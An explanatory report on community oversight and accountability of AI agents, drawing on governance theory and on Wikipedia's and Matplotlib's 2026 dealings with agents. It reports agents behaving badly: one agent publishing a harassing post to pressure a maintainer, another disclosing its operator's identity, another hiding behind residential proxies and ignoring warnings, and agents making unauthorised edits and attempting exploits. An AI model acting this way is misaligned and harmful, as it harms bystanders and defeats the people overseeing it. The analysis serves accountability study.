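# Community oversight of AI agents: who governs them and who is accountable

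## What is community oversight of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing a page, buying a ticket or driving a car, with little or no approval of each step. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and leaves the reader to act on the answer. Community oversight is any arrangement that allows people to admit, monitor, correct or stop an agent that affects their lives, work or shared resources, or allows others to do so for them. The people affected may never have used the agent or know it is there.

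Researchers disagree about where ordinary software ends and agents begin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, avoided this dispute by requiring each system to meet four conditions. The system had to work with minimal human oversight, and it had to pursue a broad objective by breaking it into parts, which in practice meant using a software tool at least three times without help. It also had to be able to change things outside the conversation and to handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The last condition excludes driverless cars, but a car's inability to do other tasks hardly matters to someone standing in the road, so a looser definition is better for thinking about oversight.

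### Four parties to one action

Suppose an airline uses an agent on its website to change bookings. The agent runs on a language model that an AI company built. A woman asks the agent to move her family to a cheaper flight. It needs four seats but finds only three, so it cancels her brother's booking. The AI company is the developer. The airline is the operator because it set the agent running and gave it its job. The woman is the user, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines as whoever issues the initial request. Her brother is an affected bystander. He gave no instructions and accepted no terms, and he may not find out about the cancellation until he gets to the airport.

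One person can have more than one role. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user. A user can even be another agent that passes on part of its task. There can also be more than one provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act separates the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of the system that runs on it, and both from the "deployer", the Act's word for an operator. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, a business-software company whose customers assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model. If the brother asks what went wrong, the model provider, HubSpot and the customer may each have part of the answer.

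Most controls on agents serve the person who gives the instructions. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but the user generally controls it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the person who grants permission and the person who needs a remedy may be different people. Community oversight is largely an attempt to help the person who needs a remedy.

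### What it takes to hold someone to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Researchers now apply this definition to AI. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only sharing information. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist. Consequences can include a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still gets people their money back.

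This definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. Publishing documents does not qualify, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise them. With agents, the usual substitute is a log, which records what the system did. Shi and DiFranzo treat a log as evidence for an accountability procedure, not a replacement for one. They examined 63 public documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described such records, two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action, and one clearly described a way for a person to challenge it. The sample was hand-picked, a single researcher did the coding, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Most of the documents were also research papers, which have little reason to describe how people can complain. But the 17 other sources, which included manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks, showed a similar pattern.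 Nine clearly described records, none described repair, and one described a way to contest an action.

Under present law, the agent itself cannot be the actor. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that studies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. Several American states, beginning with Idaho in 2022, have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws as premature and too categorical because they rule out AI personhood permanently.

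An agent is hard to hold accountable in practice as well as in law. It can produce an explanation on request, but the forum has no independent way to check it. An agent ordinarily has no money of its own to pay compensation and no career to lose, and its operator can delete it and start another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two solutions that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh have described: tying every agent to a legally responsible human, or granting the agent legal personhood along with assets from which to pay court judgments. The identity and registration systems that would show which agent did what are still missing.

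So a person or a company has to stand in the actor's place, and it can be hard to say which. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. When they all belong to one public body, a forum can hold the whole organisation to account and let it sort out the blame internally. This works much less well when the contributors are a developer, an operator and a user who have never met.

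### Rules beforehand, answers afterwards

Governing an agent means setting the rules in advance, while accountability, in Bovens's sense, comes after the fact. The two overlap in practice, because an operator who expects difficult questions will behave differently from the start, but they can fail separately. A community may write careful rules and have nobody to call on for an explanation when an agent breaks them, or it may get a full explanation of something it would never have allowed.

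Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes up the second worry in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), arguing that most schemes for accountable AI skip the decision about whether to use AI in a given area at all. In Kentucky, withdrawing an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud did not bring back the human expertise that automation had displaced from social work. Refusing the system at the outset might have preserved that expertise, but no later inquiry could have restored it.

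Oversight therefore consists of four jobs, done before, during and after an agent acts. Admitting an agent means deciding whether it may enter and on what terms. Watching it means knowing that it is present and what it is doing. Even its presence can be hard to detect, because Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI for 21 of their 30 agents. Stopping it means interrupting it before it does damage, which depends mostly on timing, since a request for approval is useless if it arrives after the payment. Redress means correction, apology or compensation for whoever the agent has harmed. It is seldom as simple as reversing the action. A programmer can restore an overwritten file in seconds but cannot take back an email the agent has already sent.

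### How much power is enough?

People invited to take part in a decision may have real influence over it or almost none. The standard tool for telling the difference comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts participation into eight rungs according to how far citizens can determine the outcome. Sherry Arnstein based the ladder on what she had seen as chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods.

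The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. Officials manipulate residents by putting them on a committee to win their support, while therapy treats the residents as the problem. One father complained to his local anti-poverty agency after a hospital sent his sick baby home and the baby died; the agency's board invited him to classes on child care. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein calls tokenism because people hear and speak but cannot make officials act on their views. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white asked why four of six planned playgrounds were going to the white district. An official gave a long technical account of land costs that most of them could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. Real power starts at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens bargain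 with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. Above it are delegated power, where citizens hold the deciding votes on a particular plan, and citizen control, where they run the programme.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. She also listed objections to community control, which can cost more, splinter public services, reward opportunists, and give people authority without the money to use it. She took these objections seriously, but no more so than the complaint that everything else had failed. Perhaps her most useful finding is that only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities had reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one of those it took angry residents to get it.

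*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ladder into four tiers. In the consumer-based tier, people use AI products and may fill in a survey. In the tier led by private organisations, companies take some public input but keep the decisions. In the government-controlled tier, the state sets binding rules and may consult the public. In the citizen-controlled tier, communities hold real authority, through bodies such as assemblies that oversee deployment or trusts that own training data, while specialists still handle technical matters in fields such as aviation.

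The scheme is useful but less clear than Arnstein's, because it combines who is in charge with how much say the public has. For example, it places a ministry that consults nobody one tier above a company that listens carefully to the public. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that top-down regulation can miss local knowledge. They present citizen bodies as a complement to markets and regulators, but don't say who would fund these bodies.

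### What agents add to an older problem

The residents Arnstein wrote about knew which authority they were dealing with. Before AI agents, people harmed by automated decisions usually did too. A claimant whose welfare office used a faulty program might never learn how it worked, but she knew which office had turned her down.

AI agents enter places whose owners have no dealings with the agents' developers and no way to negotiate terms. Many websites have a robots.txt file listing pages that automated visitors should not access, but its designers had search-engine crawlers in mind, and agents working for a user often ignore it. Six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied present themselves to websites as an ordinary browser, so their visits look like a person's. Only seven publish stable details that a site could use to recognise them.

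They also work at any hour. Six of the 30 can start when an email arrives or a database changes, then run the task with no human involved. Agents also cost little to create and often cross organisational boundaries. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), this combination makes responsibility harder to pin down than it is for traditional software.

Finally, an agent's operator may not be visible. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the Matplotlib charting library, rejected an agent's code, the agent published an attack on him. The Decoder reports that the person running the agent came forward only anonymously. Operators can have legitimate reasons for privacy, but a forum has to be able to find them to question them.

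### Five tests

Committees with identical titles can sit on very different rungs, so it helps to ask the same five things of each.

- Who sits on it? Members may come from the affected community or be the choice of the company or official under scrutiny.
- What may it see? It may get the full records, or a summary that someone else wrote.
- What can it stop? Some bodies can refuse an agent or halt it midway, while others can only advise.
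- Who must answer it? There should be a particular person or company that has to explain itself and stands to lose something.
- Who pays for it? Money decides whether members can afford the time and hire their own experts, and whether somebody can shut the body down by cutting its budget.

One of Arnstein's cases shows how the tests work. In Philadelphia, residents rejected the minor advisory role in the city's draft Model Cities application and wrote themselves a stronger one. Their Area Wide Council, a federation of neighbourhood groups, got only five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, but its representatives could attend every planning meeting and review the plans of city agencies. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and both sides had settled their differences, though the city council kept the final veto under federal law. The local Model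 Cities agency therefore had to answer to the residents, but the city council did not. The residents' group also received more than $20,000 a month, enough for organisers, planners and a payment of $7 a meeting to the residents' leaders. This gave them technical advice that did not depend on city staff, but the money came through a contract with the agency whose plans they were reviewing.

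## How do online communities deal with agents that arrive uninvited?

Volunteers have run automated programs, or bots, on Wikipedia since 2002, and other volunteers decide whether to allow each one. When AI agents began to edit articles in 2026, editors already had an approval procedure, though they had designed it for much simpler programs. Volunteer software projects face a similar problem because they invite strangers to propose changes to their code, which an agent can do as easily as a person.

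### How Wikipedia admits a bot

Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, defines a bot roughly as a program that needs no further human decisions once launched. Anyone who wants to run one on the English Wikipedia must first file a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and links to discussions in which other editors agreed that the task is needed. A completely new task usually needs a new request. This process depends on the operator knowing in advance what the program will do, as with a bot that renames categories. Someone who has told an agent to make whatever improvements it chooses can hardly know that.

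The request also has to come from an identifiable operator, who should be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work proposed. The bot gets its own account, and the account's page must identify the operator. The operator must repair any damage and deal with complaints, and should not use the bot's account to reply to them. These rules are based on the assumption that every bot has an operator whom other editors can find and who has a reputation on the site to protect.

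Next, a member of the Bot Approvals Group, technically skilled editors whom the community has approved for the role, usually authorises a short trial. The operator checks the edits and fixes the mistakes, and the bot has to work slowly enough for others to check them too. The usual limit for any bot is twenty edits a minute. A trial is very informative about a program that does the same thing every time, but less so about an agent that picks a different task each day or whose operator may switch to another model the week after.

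Other editors can comment throughout, and the group then approves or declines the request based on community agreement and the quality of the technical work. It can approve a simple job without a trial, but it is stricter with bots that have administrators' powers. Their operators must already be administrators and must show the bot's code on request. The process works only if requests arrive no faster than unpaid reviewers can read them.

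Any administrator can block an unapproved automated account without discussion, and an approved bot that misbehaves can lose its approval. The policy quotes an editor, Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. You can get into trouble for driving without one even if you drive well, and having one doesn't entitle you to run people over. Some operators also have their bot check a wiki page before acting, so that other editors can switch it off without a block. Blocking works if somebody notices the bot and if closing its account ends the problem.

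Under the policy, operators should also keep unsupervised bots from making changes that require judgement, including spelling and grammar corrections, because no program can account for every case in which an apparent mistake is correct. Exceptions include bots that undo vandalism at an error rate the community has accepted. But writing articles consists almost entirely of such judgements, so an agent that does this would probably fail the procedure even if its operator filled in every form.

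### The TomWikiAssist case

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. The fullest report is *TomWikiAssist*, published in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia. The account belonged to an agent that ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines. Its article on Long Bets, a forum for long-range wagers, was a competent summary that could have passed a quick check.

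The volunteers who check every new article recognised the style of a language model in the agent's writing and flagged the problem on 6 March. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed first and contacted the agent, which immediately identified itself as an AI. The agent then put a notice on its user page that said the same and accepted responsibility for the accuracy of its work.

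Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot. When editors asked, the agent acknowledged that it had never sought approval, as IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) also reports. The new articles also broke a guideline, in place since November 2025 and reproduced in Willison (2025), against using a language model to generate new articles from scratch. An editor also tried to halt the agent with specially designed text, which worked once and then failed.

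Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss an account's conduct. Less than a week after the block, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what the agent was for, and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to on its own. The agent answered at length and named its operator. This was awkward for the editors because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity. They could not be sure the name was correct, and if it was, there was no obvious person to blame for the disclosure.

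After further questions, the agent posted what was in effect a formal complaint. It objected to an editor calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and said that asking for its operator's identity was an attack on a private person. The block kept it from using the noticeboard where administrators hear such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. An administrator instead removed its access to the talk page.

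After it was blocked, TomWikiAssist wrote in *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on its own blog, that the block was fair but the questioning afterwards was strange. The post left out the complaint the agent had made. Gizmodo dates the post to 12 March, so the edits, the block and the argument all took place within about twelve days, well before most of the press coverage.

According to the post, the operator had set a general direction, the agent had chosen the articles, and the operator saw the edits only after they were live. A language model's description of how it came to do something is weak evidence, but the operator's version is similar. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial-modelling company Covexent, had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the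 bot-ocalypse* (2026). In an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was surprised how upset some people got, and that they seemed disoriented and even terrified.

In Bovens's terms, the editors were a forum without an actor. Only the program replied to them, while the man who had started it explained himself voluntarily to journalists. TomWikiAssist was also an unusually easy case, since it said it was an AI agent as soon as anybody asked. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which used residential proxies to make its traffic look as if it came from ordinary homes. It ignored the editors' warnings until they blocked it.

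### The rule of 20 March

Wikipedia editors had been arguing about agents since the middle of February. One discussion had drawn more than 140 comments from over 36 people by the time The Wikipedian described it. Some thought the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that the rule concerned speed and volume, and that an agent can work at a human pace.

The rule they adopted on 20 March avoids that dispute because it concerns text and applies to whoever posts it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that the rule prohibits "the use of LLMs [large language models] to generate or rewrite article content". There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate an article from another language's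 Wikipedia into English.

Wikipedia editors voted 40 to 2 for stronger rules against AI-generated content, according to ACS, the Australian computing society, which took the count from 404 Media. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, similarly describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Very few editors took part for a site of Wikipedia's size, although any editor could have joined.

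Lebleu proposed the rule with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and remove AI-written material. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), a report in Wikipedia's own newspaper, quotes Lebleu as saying the rule passed in a previously divided community because "holdouts of cautious optimism" had turned to "genuine worry". Part of that worry was about agents, which Lebleu told Adair can run all day and night and so do far more damage than a human editor, even one using a language model.

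A rule about text is practical because editors can remove an edit without proving who or what wrote it. One editor pointed out during the February discussion that Wikipedia would treat an agent and a person pretending to be an agent the same way. Its drawback is that agents do more than write. Since September 2026 Wikipedia has warned editors who paste in text with traces of a chatbot, but agents that edit through its programming interface don't paste text, so they don't trigger the warning.

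In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported a more serious intrusion. It had found unauthorised edits by agents that it believed OpenAI was running, according to *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI’s ‘Rogue’ Agents Across Its Platforms* (Gil, 2026). The agents had also tried and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool, and had generated heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service. The Foundation found no sign that they had compromised its systems or data, but it was concerned that such incidents are difficult to investigate. Volunteers could not have dealt with most of this by reviewing articles, and only an organisation with access to the servers could connect the activity to a company.

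### The Matplotlib case

Matplotlib, Scott Shambaugh's project, requires a human in the loop for new code. In February 2026, he rejected a change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and then published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. Shambaugh reconstructs how the attack came about in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which is the best evidence available.

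He began with the agent's public record on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib and many other projects keep their code. The Shamblog reports that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and an apology later in the same stretch, but left the attack online. It then kept submitting code to other projects.

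The anonymous operator later described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no AI company could see everything it was doing. Its job was to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and after the backlash told the agent only to act more professionally. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

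The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks that people usually need to get round a model's safety training and make it misbehave.

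Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without being told to at 75%. The agent already had a blog and the means to post to it, and it produced its research and two long posts faster than a person could have. Its posts read like AI prose, whereas the operator's own statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. Shambaugh cannot tell whether the operator wrote the combative lines in the personality file or the agent added some of them, following an invitation in the default version of the file. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

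Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved. The operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and could have invented the whole account, including the file. Outsiders have logs only of the agent's activity on GitHub, and the operator could have sent it messages at any time during the 59 hours. The operator may also have had a financial motive, because somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within a couple of hours of the story spreading, though he suspects unconnected opportunists.

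The remaining 5% is for the possibility that a human was posing as an AI. Nothing like this attack had happened before, and people do pretend to be agents. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network intended for agents.

The 59 hours are strong evidence against a lone human at a keyboard, but much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the order could have been one sentence long. The odds are the judgement of the man the agent attacked, though he carefully sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation. The operator's message history would probably show whether anyone gave the order, but Matplotlib's volunteers have no way to demand it.

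Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether a person ordered the harassment, because both possibilities are bad. Either people can now order personal harassment cheaply and anonymously, or software can produce it without an order. He is right about the harm, but the cause matters for prevention. Tracing operators would deter a person who gives such orders. It would do less to deter one who wrote a slightly swaggering personality file and stopped paying attention. In that case, a requirement to approve posts about named people might have helped more.

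### What the people who run agents want

What followed seems to have surprised both Jacobs and the operator of Rathbun. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives a partial answer to what people who run agents think oversight is for. It compares two new Reddit forums. The r/openclaw forum is for people who set up and run agents with OpenClaw, and r/moltbook is where people discuss Moltbook and what its agents post.

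The dataset contains 865 posts and 1,868 comments, which gave 698 usable threads. Collection ran from 1 January to 6 February 2026, but both forums became active only on 30 January, so the data cover roughly a week. A statistical model sorted the threads into three topics based on which words tend to occur together, and one researcher matched each topic to a theme, such as human control or delegating tasks.

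Shi and DiFranzo conclude that people on r/openclaw and r/moltbook both discuss human control but mean different things by it. On r/openclaw, people running agents want permissions, spending limits and a way to undo mistakes, while on r/moltbook, people watching agents talk want to know who is really speaking and whether to believe it. Human control accounted for 54.57% of the r/openclaw material and 20.11% of the r/moltbook material. Delegating tasks accounted for another 34.57% of r/openclaw but less than 1% of r/moltbook, where 79.02% fell under reliability and the risk of failure. The two distributions differed by 0.418 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and a permutation test put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at 0.0005.

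That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. Two forums about different products will use different vocabularies whatever their members think, and "openclaw" and "moltbook" are themselves among the topics' most typical words. The reliability label is also questionable, because the topic typical of r/moltbook features words such as "human", "post", "think" and "people", which suggest conversation about agents more than worry about breakdowns. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that the matching involved interpretation and that a second coder would help.

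The study also leaves out the people who have to deal with other people's agents. An operator may have careful spending limits and a reliable undo button and still send an agent to a website where it isn't welcome. Wikipedia's editors might not have known that TomWikiAssist was coming even if its operator had used every control popular on r/openclaw.

### How far volunteers can reach

These communities do very well on the first of the five tests, who sits on the body. The people who do the work make the decisions, and they need nobody's permission to exclude an agent. This is close to the top of Arnstein's ladder, at least within the site. Wikipedia's readers and Matplotlib's users are also affected and have no vote unless they contribute, but they are free to do so.

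Volunteers can see only part of what an agent does. Every edit to Wikipedia and every code submission on a public project leaves a record that anyone can examine, which is more than most people get when a company's software makes a decision about them. But the record covers only activity on that site, and it does not show the agent's instructions, the model behind it or what else it is doing. Editors learned who operated TomWikiAssist because the agent volunteered the name, and one of them then searched public code records to find out what the operator had changed. Shambaugh needed a stranger's help to work out when his attacker was active.

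Communities can stop an agent only on the sites they control. A block takes effect immediately and needs no court or regulator. But TomWikiAssist kept its blog and posted about the dispute on Moltbook, while MJ Rathbun wrote its attack on a site that Matplotlib did not control and took its code to other projects. Shambaugh could only ask MJ Rathbun's operator to shut it down. The agent's GitHub account went quiet soon afterwards, and he asked GitHub to preserve it as a public record.

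Hardly any operators have to answer to these volunteers. The bot policy obliges operators to respond only if they have applied, and those who cause trouble usually haven't. While Shambaugh was dealing with the agent, he also saw a mistake that people did answer for. The technology site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, the site admitted the error, and readers made clear whom they blamed in more than 1,300 comments. This was possible because the reporter and the publication had names and reputations. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that would identify agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

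Volunteers also do nearly all of this work in their own time. Running an agent takes its operator little effort, but checking its sources and arguing about its status can occupy several people for days. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that projects charge agents about $100 in Bitcoin for each submission, and another wondered whether a determined enough agent would extort the money from someone.

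### Is exclusion worth it?

One objection to shutting agents out is that communities will lose useful work. TomWikiAssist's edits cited sources, and by its own account the editors hardly discussed the edits. Language models can also find mistakes that people have missed. In *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, carwilb describes an experiment in which the editor Tilman Bayer asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to look for errors in each day's featured article, which appears on Wikipedia's front page. Over a month, it suggested 56 possible errors in articles that experienced editors had already checked with unusual care.

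The volunteers can fairly answer that the rule doesn't forbid what Bayer did. A person can ask a model for possible errors, check them, and correct the article in their own words. The rule does forbid doing this without a person between the model and the article, and the volunteers have reasons to want one there. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models invent things less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the encyclopedia, and praised the rule for still recognising that language models are useful. Others, including the veteran editor David Lovett, think the rule isn't strict enough.

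Online communities accept AI for some kinds of work. Wiki Education's *Vibe coding and Wikipedia, explained* (2026) reports that the Wikipedia community has accepted AI more readily in programming than in writing articles.

Enforcement is the harder problem. One editor in the February discussion bet that anyone taking part could build an agent that edited Wikipedia undetected. If so, the ban mostly catches agents that are careless or disclose what they are. TomWikiAssist disclosed what it was and lost its account, and the next operator may conclude that the agent should have kept quiet. Lebleu similarly told ForkLog that editors were lucky this agent operated openly, since others have every reason to hide.

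Still, a rule that many people evade can save work. Before 20 March, an editor who found a dubious AI-written paragraph in an existing article might have had to argue about its quality and sources, and 404 Media quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. Now the editor can remove the paragraph because AI wrote it. The rule helps only when somebody recognises the text as AI-written, and it gives honest operators no reason to come forward. A workable approval process might give them a reason, but operators must currently start by describing the task exactly, and people often use agents to avoid having to do that.

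## Who counts as affected, and who may speak for them?

When Wikipedia's editors voted on AI-written text in March 2026, nobody had to work out who could vote, because any editor can join a discussion. If a town wants to vote on delivery robots, someone first has to decide whether commuters, teenagers, or people in the next village whose pavements the robots also use can vote. The town could vote on that question, but then someone would have to decide who could take part in that vote.

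Political theorists call the question of who belongs to the group that decides the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, who named it in 1983, thought democratic theory could not solve it, because a group has to exist before it can make decisions by voting. Song (2012) replies in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that this is true only if democracy is just a procedure. If democracy also rests on a belief that people are equals, that belief can help settle who belongs. The alternative is to let every society define its own voters, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that Britain would then arguably count as a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote.

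### People affected and people governed

A popular answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Justinian's code of Roman law and note that many theorists now apply it to companies and even individuals as well as governments. The principle suits AI agents well because it supports giving a say to bystanders such as the man whose seat the airline's agent cancelled.

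The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is also very hard to limit. Robert Goodin showed why in a 2007 article, which Lagerspetz (2015) examines in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Suppose a council has two options, one that would change only Anna's life and one that would change only Ben's. If only people whom the decision actually affects have a say, nobody can tell whether Anna or Ben should take part until the decision has been made. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Money spent on one thing could always have gone to another, so this includes more or less the whole world. He concluded that "we should give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere".

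Goodin accepts that giving everyone in the world a vote is impractical and wants institutions that come as close to it as they can. Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to draw boundaries, and Goodin's reading leaves none to draw. The principle also doesn't show which compromise comes closest. If the whole world can't vote on a village's robots, that doesn't mean the country should vote on them instead of the village.

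Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, but in which a million unaffected people can also vote. Goodin argued that the million would have no reason to prefer either side, so their votes would be random and cancel out. But random votes rarely cancel exactly. With a million of them, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so the affected people would lose about 16% of the time even if they all voted the same way. Lagerspetz points out that real voters would be worse than random ones because they have prejudices and trivial preferences. For example, a million people who slightly prefer cheap deliveries could outvote a thousand who can no longer get a wheelchair along the pavement.

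The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people who have to obey the rules. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution, arguing that if women had the right to go to the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the legislature. Song calls it the coercion principle. The reasoning is that forcing people to do things overrides their autonomy, so they should help decide when that happens.

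The two principles give very different results when an agent's effects cross a border. Suppose a German supermarket chain uses an agent to order vegetables, and the agent cancels a week's beans from growers in Kenya, who lose that week's income. Under the all-affected principle, the growers should have a say in how the chain uses the agent. But so should the chain's customers, the lorry drivers, and growers in Morocco whose beans the agent might have cancelled instead. Under the all-subjected principle, the people who live under German and EU law should have a say. Somebody could actually list those people, but the list would include Germans who have never shopped at the chain and leave out the Kenyan growers.

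The all-subjected principle can also apply to people abroad. In a later chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states often apply their laws to foreigners, such as people who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorist attacks. He suggests that foreigners might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. If Germany set terms on which foreign suppliers had to deal with agents, the growers would have a claim under both principles.

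Some theorists would weight votes by how much each person has at stake. Song notes that this could give Latin Americans a greater voice than US citizens in some US trade decisions. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a variant in which everyone gets the same total voting power and chooses how to divide it among decisions. Officials would not have to measure each person's stake, but someone would still need a list of voters.

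Song herself would keep the vote within the territory of the state, because states protect the rights that make citizens political equals, fellow citizens are more willing to compromise for one another, and voters know who represents them. Her argument is persuasive for elections, but the growers hardly need a vote in German ones. Fung and Gray point out that people can also have influence through a right to speak, a union, or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. *Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a group may do to other people instead of enlarging the group. A rule that the agent cannot cancel an order until a person has heard the grower's objection would probably do more for the growers than a few thousand votes among tens of millions. Being affected by an agent is a good reason to get a hearing and a remedy, but a weaker reason to get a vote.

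### What makes someone a representative?

Thousands of growers cannot all attend a meeting, so somebody has to speak for them. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the usual starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin identified two formal features of representation, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the position, such as an election. Accountability means that the people represented, acting as the forum in Bovens's sense, can punish a representative who ignores their wishes, usually by voting for someone else. Neither feature guarantees that the representative will do the job well. Pitkin thought representing people meant acting in their interest while staying responsive to them.

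One person can hardly speak for a large group whose members disagree. In *Representation and Social Perspective* (2000), a chapter also published in Portuguese as *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (2006), Iris Marion Young argued that no representative can speak as all the members would, and that it is a mistake to expect it. In her view, the representative and the group need to stay connected, with the group authorising the representative at the start and the representative explaining their actions afterwards. Young also distinguished people's interests and opinions from their social perspective, which they share with others in a similar position in society and which shows in the questions they ask. Two wheelchair users may disagree about whether to allow delivery robots, but both are likely to ask how wide the pavement is.

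Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) starts from the fact that many people who speak for others were never elected. It describes representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, which can accept or reject it. A charity might present its director to a city council as the voice of disabled residents who are frightened of robots. That claim both describes the residents and offers to speak for them, and either part may be wrong. The residents can always answer back, as in Saward's example, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But they have to hear about the claim first, and a confident spokesperson can leave them with less of a voice than before.

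People can also become informal representatives, sometimes without knowing it, because others treat them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Wendy Salkin's work on such cases. For example, a reporter who quotes one angry resident as the voice of her street may have made her its representative without asking her or her neighbors.

The obvious safeguard is to ask the people being spoken for. Saward argues in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent people gains some democratic legitimacy when "an appropriate constituency" accepts it under certain conditions. That is sensible, but it brings back the boundary problem, because someone has to decide which constituency is appropriate.

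### Who could speak for people who need home care?

Suppose a city plans to use an agent to schedule home carers' visits and rearrange them when a carer is ill. About 4% of residents depend on these visits, and if the agent makes a mistake, someone may spend the morning in bed waiting for help.

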